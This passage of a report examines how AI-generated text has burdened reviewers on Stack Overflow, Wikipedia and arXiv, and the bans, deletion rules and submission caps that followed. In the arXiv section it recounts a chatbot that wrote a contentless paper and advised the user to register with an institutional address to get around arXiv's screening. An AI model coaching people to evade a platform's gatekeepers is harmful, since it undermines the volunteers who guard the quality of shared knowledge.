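Borwankar and colleagues checked their results in two other ways. First, they studied Italy's temporary nationwide block on ChatGPT in spring 2023. The block came about four months after the tool's release, so its effects are easier to separate from those of the release. But Italians lost easy access to ChatGPT, while Stack Overflow's users could still consult it and were only forbidden to post what it wrote. Second, they ran an experiment in which 440 participants responded to scenarios covering both kinds of restriction. Again, people did more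 to display their knowledge when AI-generated content was off limits. Because the experimenters controlled the restriction, this is better evidence than the Reddit comparison of why answers got longer. Still, people may respond to a scenario differently from how volunteers behave over months of answering questions.

### Fewer questions and fewer future reviewers

Monthly questions on Stack Overflow peaked at 207,000 in March 2014 and had fallen to 1,442 by July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* reported 3,862 questions in December 2025, 78% fewer than a year earlier.

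The decline began around 2014, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead*, so AI can't be responsible for all of it. The best causal estimates cover the first six months after ChatGPT's release. *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* estimates an average reduction in questions of 14%, growing to 28% by May 2023. A *PNAS Nexus* study by Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that activity fell 25% within six months, relative to similar platforms whose users had restricted access to ChatGPT, according to INET Oxford's *New study reveals impact of ChatGPT on public knowledge sharing*. The ban was in force for almost all of that time, so these estimates may include some of its effect. They also predate the steepest losses, which Techzine attributes to AI assistants built into programmers' editing software. That explanation is plausible but much harder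 to test, because few programming communities remain unaffected to serve as a comparison.

ChatGPT added to the work of Stack Overflow's reviewers within days by flooding the site with bad answers. It also reduced their work more gradually as users left, since fewer questions bring fewer answers to check. By July 2026 the whole site received about 47 questions a day, so volume alone is unlikely to overwhelm reviewers now.

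The questions that remain are harder, though. Han and colleagues had an AI model grade the difficulty of 54,600 Python questions. The share it classed as advanced rose from 15% before ChatGPT to 54% three years later, while the share it classed as basic fell from a third to under 7%. The code in the questions also became more complex, which supports the finding without relying on the model's grading. Easy questions disappeared mainly from subjects that Stack Overflow had already covered extensively, where chatbots had the most material to learn from. In *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet*, Helic and Santos (2025) also found that questions had become harder, and that questions and answers had grown longer.

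The share of advanced questions grew about 3.6-fold over three years, but the total number of questions on the site shrank by a larger factor in 2025 alone, so there are almost certainly fewer advanced questions than before. Answers to these probably take longer to check, however, and fewer people are competent to check them. Even if answers and reviewer hours fell at the same rate, longer checks would increase the load on reviewers.

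The site also has a harder time developing new reviewers. Contributors qualify by earning reputation points, and they need 10,000 for even limited access to moderation tools. Beginners could earn their first points by answering easy questions. As those questions move to chatbots, the site loses some of the people who might have become reviewers years later, a loss that today's question counts don't measure.

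It isn't clear whether the site is mainly losing casual visitors or experts. In *Heterogeneous Effects of Generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) on Knowledge Seeking*, Quinn and Gutt (2025) expected casual users to cut back on questions more than committed members, and estimated a fall of 18.2% for casual users. Few of those users would have been reviewing at the time. But Wu and colleagues cite another study in which the number and quality of answers fell substantially, particularly among heavy users. University of Auckland research also suggests that highly skilled contributors are withdrawing as AI makes their knowledge harder to tell apart from generated text, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Stack Overflow's Decline Signals a Bigger AI Knowledge Problem*. Losing them immediately reduces reviewer capacity, especially for the specialised questions that now make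 up much of the site.

Some of the reviewers who left still do similar work elsewhere. After the strike, several contributors moved to Codidact, a non-profit site with a similar design that former Stack Exchange members had begun building in 2019. It is much smaller, and its volunteers have struggled to coordinate across time zones. Others stayed on Stack Exchange because they knew of nowhere else where people answered questions so carefully. A former moderator who had helped set up an alternative site told Wu and colleagues that communities break up rather than move together to a new site.

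## Tracing claims to sources on Wikipedia

Someone who doubted an answer on Stack Overflow could run the code or rely on what they already knew. On Wikipedia, they can also check the cited source. Under the site's verifiability policy, that source should contain the claim, so a reviewer can often check a sentence without being an expert. Chatbots also cite sources, but the usual problem with their citations has been that the source exists but doesn't contain the claim.

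### Real sources without the claim

The most detailed evidence comes from Wiki Education, a non-profit that brings in about 19% of new active editors on English Wikipedia, mostly through university courses. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (January 2026) describes an audit of all 3,078 articles the organisation's participants had created since 2022. An AI detector called Pangram flagged 178 of them, or about 6%. In the summer of 2025, about half the staff spent a month checking the flagged articles against their sources.

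Only 7% of the flagged articles, about a dozen, had invented sources, although that was the expected problem. More than two-thirds of the flagged articles failed the source check, typically because a plausible sentence cited a real, relevant-looking source that didn't contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed this way.

Volunteers have found similar errors elsewhere on the site. 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, describes an article about the beetle *Estola albosignata*. Its AI-written passages cited German and French sources that existed but were off topic, and the French one was about a different organism.

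An invented source is fairly easy to catch. The reviewer searches for the title or follows the link, software can do much of this, and one invented source is good evidence that the author never opened any of the sources cited. A real source passes these tests whether or not it supports the claim, so the reviewer has to get hold of it, which may require a subscription or a library, and read it. They can stop if they find a supporting passage, but to be sure there is none, they have to read everything the footnote might refer to. Even then, they don't know whether the claim is true. They can delete the claim or look for a better source, and then they have to repeat the process for the next sentence.

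Suppose an article has 20 claims, each citing a different source. At one minute per source, an editor can confirm that all the sources exist in 20 minutes. Reading them to check the claims would take more than three hours at ten minutes per source.

The spot checks that Wikipedia's patrollers make would still catch the worst articles. If 90% of an article's claims fail verification, a patroller who compares three of them with their sources will miss the problem once in a thousand times. If 20% fail, the same check will miss it about half the time. But the patroller has to look for the particular claim in the source. Someone who only confirms that the sources are real and respectable would pass both articles. Wiki Education says that most of the text it later removed had seemed acceptable on a cursory review.

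Cleaning up the articles took far longer than the contributors had probably spent writing them. Wiki Education staff moved recent work back to draft pages, cut some articles down to a few lines and proposed deleting others. Other Wikipedia editors blocked several of those deletions, even though Wiki Education considered the articles entirely hallucinated.

Staff didn't check the other 2,900 articles in the same way, so the audit had no comparison group. People misread sources too, and nobody knows how often the students' own writing would have failed the check. Staff also knew the detector had flagged every article they read, which may have made them stricter. And a detector is more likely to catch text pasted in unchanged than text that was carefully revised, so the flagged articles may have been worse than AI-assisted articles in general. The two-thirds figure therefore applies only to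 newcomers' flagged articles and isn't an error rate for all AI-assisted writing.

It also describes chatbots up to mid-2025. Sage Ross, Wiki Education's chief technology officer and a longtime Wikipedia editor, said in September 2026 that current models can get facts right and point to useful sources. But matching each claim to the source behind it "is where AI usually completely breaks down", according to Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026). At the same event, an art historian who teaches with Wikipedia said he had found a verification failure in every flagged text he examined. Neither gave a new count.

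### Alerts for newcomers

In the autumn of 2025, Wiki Education began checking participants' edits in near real time. It automatically emailed anyone whose text Pangram flagged, and used a new training module to tell participants never to paste chatbot text into Wikipedia. The system produced 1,406 alerts in the second half of the year, but only 314 concerned live articles. Most came from practice pages and early exercises, where participants could be warned before they did any harm.

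Wiki Education reports that 5% of the 6,357 new editors that autumn had an alert in a live article. It had expected about 25% based on earlier trends, and it attributes the difference to its interventions.

The 25% is a weak baseline because it assumes that a steep rise would have continued. Use of a new tool often levels off, and the study had no control group without the emails and training to show whether that had happened. Students may also have heard more warnings about AI from their universities. The detector that triggered the emails also measured the result. Some participants may have stopped using chatbots, while others may have learned to reword the output until the alerts stopped.

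Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), an update from July, reports that the share of flagged work in its student programme peaked in spring 2025 and then fell to just above 10%. The autumn figure of 5% counts people with alerts in live articles, while the 10% is the share of students' work that Pangram flagged, mostly in drafts and exercises, so the two figures don't show that the problem doubled. A fall from an observed peak is better evidence than a shortfall against a projection, but there is still no control group, and Wiki Education says it has no good way of assessing how much AI text the detector misses.

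A less conspicuous change, in how staff handle suspected AI text, may matter more for reviewers. When Pangram flags text in a live article, staff remove it and ask the contributor to confirm every claim by quoting the passage it came from. If the contributor can do this, the text may return, whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. The contributor now does the slow search, and the reviewer only has to compare a sentence with a quotation. A chatbot could invent the quotation too, but searching a source for exact words is much easier than proving that an idea appears nowhere in it.

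Wiki Education also has a new training exercise in which participants take an article containing text that Pangram flagged in an earlier participant's work, read the cited source and try to verify the claim. This could teach more people to check sources, though most students stop editing when their course ends.

### How large was the flood?

Reviewers' accounts suggest the problem is much larger than 178 articles. In the discussion before a new deletion rule in August 2025, one reviewer described being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts" (*How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content*).

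The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, looked for a surge in the records of Articles for Creation, the queue for newcomers' drafts. Its first analysis found no significant jump in acceptances or deletions since 2023. The Foundation called the result "Inconclusive" because the data were incomplete, and recommended continuing to watch the backlog. Samwalton9-WMF (2025) then made a rougher count in *How has the reviewer workload at English Wikipedia's Articles for Creation…*, using the short notes that Wikipedia stores with each edit. By that count, monthly submissions in 2025 were about 23% above their earlier average and reviews were up about 25%, while the acceptance rate had barely changed.

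The number of different drafts rose by only about 13%. People were therefore resubmitting drafts more often, which explains roughly two-fifths of the increase. Chatbots may have made it easier to revise and resubmit a declined draft. Or volunteers may have held a drive to clear the backlog in the spring, and reviewing more drafts would have meant declining more that people could then resubmit.

Figures for earlier years show even less evidence of a surge. Administrators deleted 131,854 draft pages in 2021 but only 104,986 in 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared. The 2021 figure may be high partly because more people took up editing during COVID lockdowns. Deletions also lag behind submissions, because many drafts are deleted only after six months without edits.

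Both the counts and the complaints could be right. The review counts omit drafts that administrators delete without a formal review, as they often do with obvious chatbot output. There can't have been an enormous number of these, because total deletions didn't jump either. The submission count also omits drafts that people put in the queue by typing the submission code themselves, as chatbots may tell them to do.

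Longer checking times could explain more of the gap. If submissions rise by 23% and each takes 50% longer to check, the work rises by about 85%. The Foundation's data don't include how long reviewers spend on a draft. The extra work also probably fell on few people. If one or two dozen volunteers still do much of the reviewing, as a reviewer estimated in 2015, even a moderate increase would be very noticeable to them.

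Reviewers kept up for a while. The backlog fell below 500 in early June 2025, compared with 3,270 in December 2022, but then began to grow again, as it had after earlier drives. The acceptance share may have stayed stable because the extra drafts were about as good as the old ones, or because reviewers let through more bad drafts that looked respectable. Finding out which would require a second check of accepted drafts.

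Much of the AI text also never passes through this queue, because people add it to existing articles. In March 2026 Lebleu, a volunteer who edits as Chaotic Enby, told 404 Media that more and more reports to administrators concerned language models and that "editors were being overwhelmed" (*Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*). The Foundation's counts stop in October 2025, so we can't use them to confirm this or to tell whether the rules that followed reduced the load. They make a several-fold rise in drafts before that date unlikely.

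### Rules that shorten the check

Deleting a Wikipedia article usually requires a week of discussion. Since August 2025, administrators on the English edition have been able to skip the discussion for pages that were clearly written by a language model and not reviewed by a human. One editor flags the page, and an administrator checks and deletes it. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* describes two kinds of evidence that qualify a page. It may contain remarks meant for the chatbot's user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", or its citations may be clearly wrong because the sources don't exist or have nothing to do with the subject.

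The rule mainly speeds up deletion after a reviewer has found a problem. It also lets reviewers skip the source check when the chatbot's remarks are still in the text. Lebleu, who helped write the rule, argued that an author who missed those remarks can't have reviewed anything else. But the rule doesn't cover the most common error in Wiki Education's audit, citing a relevant source that lacks the claim, because a reviewer has to read the source to find the error. Lebleu called the rule a "band-aid". 林 notes that a high score from an AI detector isn't valid grounds for speedy deletion.

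On 24 November 2025, the English Wikipedia adopted a guideline whose only instruction was that language models "should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (Willison, 2025). Like Stack Overflow's ban, it let reviewers reject a draft without working out what was wrong with it. However, it added no new deletion procedure and didn't apply to text added to existing articles. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that many editors saw the guideline as a placeholder.

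German Wikipedia had already gone further. In a vote that ended on 15 February 2026, its editors banned text that a language model had created or edited, in articles and on discussion pages. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) gives the result as 208 to 108. Editors may still use AI to correct spelling and grammar, or to translate if someone fully checks the translation. Repeat offenders can be permanently blocked, but only when the evidence is very clear. Several opponents argued that such a big change should need a two-thirds majority, which the proposal missed by three votes.

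The English edition banned the use of language models to generate or rewrite article text on 20 March 2026. 404 Media reported the vote as 40 to 2, some other reports said 44 to 2, and Adair says only that more than 40 editors took part. Far fewer people took part than in Germany's vote. Editors may still accept a model's suggestions for improving their own writing, as long as the model adds no content, and separate guidance covers translation.

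A few months earlier, a proposal to expand the November guideline had failed. Lebleu, who proposed the March version, said that cautious optimism had since turned to worry. One recent worry was AI agents, which can edit continuously without a person involved. Earlier that month, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles and edited others.

The March ban extends the intake rule to existing articles and ends most arguments over whether AI text is good enough to keep. The reviewer still has to show that a model wrote it. Under the guideline, style alone isn't enough to act on, because some people naturally write in a similar style, according to Quartz. For a single suspicious edit, a failed source check is often the best evidence.

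Since 24 September 2026, the English edition's visual editor has also shown a warning when someone pastes text that contains a chatbot's hidden metadata. The warning can stop a careless contributor before a reviewer has to act, but contributors can avoid it by retyping the text or removing the metadata.

### Removing text unread

Editors found a way to avoid more source checks when they dealt with the Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with AI. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes translations with swapped sources and new, unsourced sentences. A draft about the La Bourdonnaye family cited a specific page of a book for the family's origins, but Lebleu found that the page didn't mention the family. The exact page number made that error unusually quick to confirm. To avoid picking only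 bad examples, Lebleu also checked the first few translations on a list and found errors there too.

One of the association's job ads offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week, with an expected output of 5 to 20 articles a week. At 40 hours, that leaves two to eight hours for each article, including any checking of sources. Jonathan Zimmermann, the association's founder, replied that the association pays by the hour and sets no fixed quota. He acknowledged errors and said some of the problem cases came from translators who had produced unusually many articles for the time they spent.

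Editors decided not to ban the translators as a group. Under their rule, a translator who receives four valid warnings within six months for text that fails a source check will be blocked if anyone finds another example. After these five failures, editors may delete the translator's work, which can include dozens of articles, without checking it, unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it.

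Zimmermann objected that the rule applied only to his translators and said he would prefer the same standards for everyone. The association also began requiring translators to have a second AI model compare each finished draft with the original. This comparison could catch omissions and additions, but it wouldn't reveal whether the original article had misrepresented its sources.

By mid-2026 English Wikipedia had a similar rule for everyone. Its guideline *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content* lets editors undo a series of someone's edits without reviewing them once the community has established that the person has a history of using AI. The person must be blocked for AI use, be inactive, or have admitted using AI and agreed to the clean-up. Otherwise, other editors must agree on a public noticeboard that removal is justified. The edits must also match the timing and pattern of ones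 that were very likely AI-generated. If the person is blocked, editors must allow time for an appeal, usually about a week. Articles with no other significant author go through a five-day deletion process.

Anyone can restore the text if they first review it and its sources closely and take responsibility for it. The person who wants to keep doubtful text now has to check its sources, whereas previously the person who wanted to remove it had to find the fault. Stack Overflow's moderators had also started judging users when they couldn't judge every answer, but their ban gave users no comparable way to save an answer by showing that it was right.

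Removing edits without reading them removes some good ones. The loss is small if the editor's other edits were like those in Wiki Education's worst articles, and larger if they used a chatbot only occasionally. Inactive editors are unlikely to object, so their good work survives only if someone else checks it.

### Wrongly accused editors

Opponents of the German ban said that it lacked reliable criteria for proving AI use and would lead to endless arguments over suspected violations. The ban's instruction not to block anyone in doubtful cases protects innocent editors, but it also makes the ban easy to evade. The English edition has the same difficulty, but some of its editors still want a stricter rule. David Lovett, a veteran editor, told Adair that he liked the spirit of the March rule but didn't think it went far enough.

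Accusations can be mistaken even when the detector is right about the text. Several flags in Wiki Education's courses came from passages that students had copied, as a starting point, from Wikipedia articles to which other people had already added AI text. Many participants also said they had used only Grammarly, a writing assistant. In Wiki Education's experience, Grammarly's small corrections never set off an alert, but text from its more advanced features did. Some of these participants may not have realised they were submitting AI-generated prose.

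Verifiability gives a contributor accused of using a chatbot a better defence than arguing about style. Proving that no chatbot was involved is almost impossible, but a contributor who has read the sources can show where each claim came from. Wiki Education's instructors found conversations with students easier when they focused on verifiability. Students often insisted that they had written the text themselves, but trying to find the claims in the sources convinced many instructors that chatbots can't yet write verifiable text for Wikipedia. Still, a newcomer who did everything properly may face hours of extra work and might reasonably give up, and none of the rules includes a count of how often this happens.

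A blanket ban also takes useful help away from people who can check the output. Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025), in *LLMs in Wikipedia*, interviewed 16 editors who had used language models on the site. Experienced editors knew how to make the output follow Wikipedia's rules, and other editors responded well to their work. Newcomers used the models to fill gaps in their knowledge but couldn't yet judge the output, and other editors often rejected it. The sample is small and includes only people who had chosen to use AI, and the interviews predate the bans. But if the difference holds more widely, a contributor's ability to check the output matters more than whether a model helped with the writing. On Korean Wikipedia, trusted editors have used their own AI tool, WikiVault.

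## Trusted editors with an AI tool on Korean Wikipedia

Most people who use the AI tool WikiVault on Korean Wikipedia are experienced editors, and the software labels the edits they make with it. On English Wikipedia, reviewers usually have to guess whether a contributor used a chatbot. If reviewers on Korean Wikipedia still fall behind, spam and concealment can't be the reason. Song and colleagues interviewed ten of the tool's 55 users and analysed the site's public records up to 23 February 2026.

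Ted Yoo, a Korean editor, developed the tool with support from the country's Wikimedia association, according to Wikipedia's WikiVault page, and is also one of the study's four authors. The researchers invited one interviewee, apparently Yoo, to become a co-author after the interview. That person didn't analyse their own answers, and the team compared its interpretations with other interviews and the site's logs. Even with these precautions, the study is not independent of the tool's developer. The edit counts are less open to doubt than the interpretations, because anyone can recompute them from public data.

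The project began in response to a shortage of editors. One interviewee said that Korean Wikipedia had roughly 10% as many articles as the English edition but only about 2.5% as many active contributors, so each contributor has about four times as many articles to look after as an English one does. Korean-language sources are also relatively scarce, so editors rely heavily on translating English articles. Earlier translation software often garbled the markup for links, footnotes and fact boxes, and one editor found it easier to translate from scratch.

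### From English article to Korean page

An editor picks an English article, selects the parts to translate and can add instructions. The software looks up Korean equivalents for the links and templates, a language model translates the text, and the software then repairs the markup. The editor sees both versions side by side, revises the Korean one and can publish it directly. At launch the model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to *WikiProject Korea/WikiVault*, an English summary of the tool's documentation by the Wikipedia editor grapesurgeon.

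WikiVault can also search the web and draft an article from what it finds, but translation accounted for about 99% of its use. When one editor tried drafting an article on a Korean stew, the tool returned only blogs and columns that Wikipedia wouldn't accept, so the editor had to look for other sources.

The tool stays off until a registered user switches it on in their preferences. Its creators added this step because they feared that editors would otherwise create many articles quickly and leave others to clean up. A notice tells users that they must review the translation, and a tag in the page's history marks each assisted edit, although users can technically bypass it. No second person has to approve a translation before it is published.

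### The output of 55 people

These are the totals for encyclopedia articles from the tool's launch in spring 2025 to 23 February 2026.

| | All of Korean Wikipedia | With WikiVault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editors | 49,080 | 55 | 0.11% |
| Edits | 1,513,717 | 9,566 | 0.63% |
| New articles | 68,642 | 7,607 | 11.1% |
| Added text, in bytes | 813.7 million | 220.0 million | 27.0% |

Nearly 80% of the users had made more than 1,000 edits before they first tried the tool. On average, an assisted edit added about 58 times as much text as an unassisted one, so assisted edits' share of all edits greatly understates how much text needed review. The hurdle limited how many people used WikiVault but not how much each could produce.

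Some of this text would have appeared without the tool, because many of the same editors already translated by hand. The 27% is therefore the tool's share of what people added, and the increase the tool caused is probably smaller. Song and colleagues also report that pages edited with WikiVault received 36.6% of all page views. That figure is doubtful because it rests on an unexplained total of 8.8 million views, or about nine per article in almost ten months.

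### Comparing articles with and without the tool

Song and colleagues made two comparisons to see what happened to the articles afterwards. The first covers 1,767 articles that already existed when someone first edited them with WikiVault. They paired each with an article that nobody had edited with the tool, and measured how the difference between the two changed. Both articles in a pair dated from the same month, either both or neither had an English counterpart, and they had similar topics, length, readership and editing activity over the previous four weeks.

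In the week of the edit, the assisted articles grew to about nine times their previous length relative to the comparison articles. Four weeks later, the ratio had fallen to 2.6. The paper doesn't explain this drop. Later deletions seem unlikely to account for most of it, because in the week after the edit the share of articles that lost any text was only 5.4 percentage points higher than in the comparison group.

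Readership rose by 42% in the week of the edit and had roughly doubled by the fourth week, although the confidence interval for the fourth week runs from a 6% increase to almost a fourfold one. Editors may have chosen some subjects because they were in the news, which would have brought in readers anyway.

The assisted articles were also 8.2 percentage points more likely to receive another human edit in the following week. The difference shrank to 1.9 points by the third week and was no longer statistically significant by the fourth. The first-week increase is large in relative terms, since people edited only about 1% of the comparison articles in a typical week, but roughly nine in ten assisted articles still received no further human edit in that first week. The edit count is also a poor measure of review because it includes edits by the person who used the tool and misses reviewers who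 read an article and found nothing to change.

The second comparison matches 4,360 articles created with WikiVault to other new articles by week of creation, broad topic and whether an English version existed. The WikiVault articles were 68% longer at creation and still 65% longer twelve weeks later. They had almost 30% more readers than the others for the first two weeks, but only about half as many in weeks 11 and 12.

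Editors were 13.6 percentage points more likely to remove text from WikiVault articles than from other articles in the week the articles were created. After that, the WikiVault articles received hardly any more editing than the others, though they were much longer. They may have needed little correction, or few people may have read them closely enough to correct them.

This comparison is weaker than the first because a new article has no earlier history to match on. The researchers didn't match the articles' authors either, and experienced editors may write longer articles with or without AI. The comparison also included only articles with complete records for twelve weeks, so it probably excludes those that administrators deleted sooner.

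Neither comparison tests accuracy. The project's original questions included whether assisted edits were reverted more often and how the tool affected sourcing, according to Wikipedia's WikiVault page, but the paper doesn't answer either directly. Most of the text survived, but that isn't good evidence that it was right, because so few people edited the articles again.

### What reviewing a translation involves

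The notice makes users responsible for reviewing translations, but the interviewees had very different ideas of what that required. One compared WikiVault's version with both the English original and Google Translate. Another usually published straight away and put the review on a personal list for later. A third saw no need for extensive review because the output was hard to distinguish from their own translations.

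Comparing the Korean text with the English doesn't test the English article's sources, and some users didn't check them. One said that using WikiVault meant assuming the English article's sources were "reasonably sound", because works that require library access are often hard to get in Korea. An unsupported claim in the English article can therefore enter the Korean one with its footnote intact. The Open Knowledge Association now tells its paid translators to include a sentence only if they have checked that a cited source clearly supports it.

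Zimmermann, the association's founder, reports in *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026) that 119 AI-assisted translations took 1,068 hours, or about nine hours each, and that human checking is the slowest step. Translators changed 27% of the AI's text before publication. About three-quarters of their corrections fixed problems the AI had introduced, and the rest fixed weaknesses in the original article. Between 5% and 6% of the errors altered the meaning.

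These figures come from the association itself and cover ten language pairs, so they may not apply to Korean. But WikiVault's users created nearly 180 articles a week, and only 10 to 20 people used it in a typical week. At nine hours per article, each would have had to work 80 to 160 hours a week. Their articles may have been shorter or easier, but they must have spent far less than nine hours on each one.

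Zimmermann also writes that editors flagged well under 1% of the association's 10,000 articles for serious problems such as invented citations. That figure includes only the problems someone noticed, so, as with the Korean articles, it could be low because the work was good or because editors did little checking.

An accurate, well-sourced translation can still be unsuitable for Korean Wikipedia. English Wikipedia may accept a sourced description of an athlete as "one of the world's best", but one Korean administrator considered that a breach of the Korean edition's neutrality policy. The same administrator corrected Central Asian names that had Russian-derived spellings. Another editor added background that writers of English articles assume their readers know. A third thought the English article on Malaysia was well written but might not match how Malaysians see their country or what Korean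 readers need to know.

WikiVault translates only from English, so these editorial choices all come from one edition. The administrator had begun to see more editors treat English Wikipedia's layout and style as the correct ones. To find such problems, a reviewer must know Korean Wikipedia's policies and sometimes the subject, so fewer people can do this than can compare two texts.

The evidence for this influence comes from interviews, and the researchers didn't count how often it happened. They found that the amount of text added to articles without an English counterpart stayed fairly stable, so the imports didn't noticeably displace local work. Editors organised an event to write about Korean subjects after some worried that the site would become a mirror of the English one. One interviewee thought that articles increasingly needed something distinctively Korean to earn the site's highest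 quality rating.

### The backlog and the daily limit

Korean Wikipedia already had a category for translations awaiting review, and volunteers had held events to repair the worst ones. They expected WikiVault to add to this work, but not by as much as it did. One interviewee said 3,366 articles remained in the category. Some may be older machine translations, since the category predates the tool. If each needed an hour, 20 volunteers giving four hours a week would take 42 weeks to clear them, even if nobody translated anything new.

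Editors first tried to increase reviewer capacity by creating a separate category for unreviewed WikiVault articles and forming a team to work through them. When the backlog persisted, they looked for ways to reduce the number of new articles arriving for review. One editor, worried that someone would propose banning AI altogether, as other editions were doing, suggested limiting each user's daily translations and letting administrators restrict people who abused the tool. The limits were easy to program, but the community treated them as a policy decision and debated them publicly. A daily limit on each user's requests to WikiVault took effect on 23 February 2026.

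The study's data end on the same day, so the limit's effect on the backlog is unknown. Before the limit, an active user created roughly one to three articles a day on average. A limit well above that would restrain only the heaviest users, or others on unusually busy days. The limit counts requests to the tool, so someone could stay within it without ever reviewing a translation. A cap on each person's unreviewed translations would be more closely tied to reviewer capacity. But if a limit is too strict, people may switch to ordinary chatbots, whose text carries no tag.

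Korean reviewers still didn't have enough time to check AI text, even though experience, good faith and open labelling spared them most of the work of identifying it. It is harder to explain from one case why the community restricted WikiVault instead of banning it. Song and colleagues point to the tool's local origins, its restricted availability and the tags. But all ten interviewees had used WikiVault, so the study provides less evidence about editors who avoided it, who may have been more willing to ban it. The effect of the tags is the easiest to trace. They let editors track WikiVault's backlog separately and argue about a known amount of work instead of whose prose looked artificial.

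The tool may also affect the supply of future reviewers. Most of its users learned the site's rules by editing without it, and Song and colleagues ask how others will gain that experience if AI-assisted translation becomes the main way to contribute. One newcomer, whose mentor had recommended WikiVault, said that without it he might have given up while trying to learn the site's technical conventions. The ten months studied were too short to show whether people who start this way go on to review other editors' work.

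## Limiting submissions at arXiv

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has allowed each person at most two new submissions per calendar month, across all fields. Boboris (2026) announced the cap on arXiv's behalf in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* and called it a stopgap. Unlike Korean Wikipedia's daily limit, which applied only to users of one AI tool, arXiv's cap also applies to scientists who never use AI. It was arXiv's fourth attempt in a year to reduce its moderators' work.

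| Month | Submissions to arXiv |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2025 | about 26,000 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026 | 42,152 |

The 2025 figure comes from Singh (2025), who interviewed arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg. The October 2026 figure comes from Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The other figures are arXiv's own. Growth averaged about 10% a year from 2016 to 2024, then rose to 26% in the year to September 2025 and 55% in the following year.

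Submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, according to 闻 (2026), while submissions to the other categories combined roughly doubled. Some of that growth must reflect more people doing research on AI, so it doesn't measure how many papers AI wrote.

### From upload to announcement

A first-time author needs an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field. Once they upload a paper, software screens it and a volunteer moderator looks at it. Either can put it on hold for closer review. The moderators then approve the paper for announcement, move it to another category or decline it. Authors can appeal, but arXiv sometimes wants a journal to accept the paper first, and section chairs seldom overrule a moderator's judgement of the content.

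Ginsparg calls moderators' usual check "the one look approximation to peer review". Moderators used to skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day, and someone who knew the field could quickly spot an author who didn't. Now the abstract and even single paragraphs can look reasonable when the argument is missing steps, and the moderator finds the gaps only by following the argument. If a skim takes one minute and a closer reading ten, twelve papers take two hours a day instead of twelve minutes. Writing a paper can take less time than skimming it. 闻 recounts how the researcher Raphael Wimmer used an AI tool to write up, in 54 seconds, an experiment he had never done.

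Rejection rates had long been low and stable, but Ginsparg's data show a sharp rise since 2023. CERN Courier (2026) reports that holds have risen even faster and that many end in rejection. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told the magazine that these cases put "a major strain" on staff and moderators, but gave no percentages. The 40,363 submissions in September 2026 generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

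Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that good papers "can be delayed for days or weeks as a result" (Gault, 2026). The typical paper doesn't seem to have been delayed that long, at least up to mid-2026. The submission and announcement dates of about 64,000 papers, sampled from 2015 onwards, show no lasting rise in the overall delay, and in most categories the median was one working day. Some papers waited much longer, especially in the computers and society category, where the median was two working days but a tenth of papers took about 21 or more. These data include only papers that arXiv eventually announced, so they miss rejected papers and any still on hold. They also end before the record months of September and October.

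### Four rules in a year

The first rule, announced on 31 October 2025, covers review articles and position papers in computer science. Review articles summarise a topic, and position papers argue for an opinion. Under *Attention Authors* (2025), arXiv will consider them only after a journal or conference has peer reviewed and accepted them. According to 404 Media, arXiv explained that language models had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write". Many of the reviews it received were little more than annotated bibliographies, according to The Decoder. Formally, arXiv was only enforcing its existing rules more strictly. Moderators now have to recognise the type of paper and check the proof of acceptance, but they don't have to judge the paper's quality.

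The second rule changed endorsement. Previously, newcomers could qualify with an email address from a university or research institution. That was weak evidence of expertise, since alumni and hospital staff can have such addresses. Ginsparg's son once asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. Within five minutes, it produced a professional-looking paper with no technical content, recommended arXiv and advised him to register with an institutional address.

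From 21 January 2026, an institutional address was no longer enough for a new submitter to post on arXiv. Jones (2026) reports that Ralph Wijers, chair of arXiv's editorial council, described the change as a response to a growing number of fraudulent submissions. The rule fits Ginsparg's finding that most of the surge in 2025 came from new submitters, not from established authors who had lowered their standards. Moderators can apply it without reading anything, and established authors do the judging instead when they decide whom to vouch for.

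The third rule, from May 2026, bans authors for one year if they submit unchecked AI output. Unlike the other three, it requires someone to find evidence in the paper itself.

The fourth is the October cap. Boboris writes that before AI there was a practical limit to how many papers one person could produce, and moderators restricted the few who went far beyond it. Now nobody knows what a reasonable rate is. The cap covers all categories together, and a rejected paper still counts as one of the two allowed submissions because moderators have spent time on it. A paper doesn't count if the submitter withdraws it before it is announced. Since 2024, nobody may have more than three submissions in progress at once.

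Software can enforce the cap without anyone opening a paper. Counting rejections toward the cap also gives authors more reason to choose their best work than they had when they could easily make another attempt. As in Lawford's model of journal quotas, this improves the submissions moderators receive only if authors can tell which of their papers are good.

### What the one-year ban catches

Dietterich announced the one-year ban on 14 May 2026. It applies when there is "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check a language model's output. His examples, as 404 Media reported, were references to papers that don't exist and remarks left by the chatbot, such as an instruction to fill in a table with the real numbers. He argued that nothing in such a paper can be trusted. After the ban, arXiv would consider the author's papers only once a peer-reviewed venue had accepted them.

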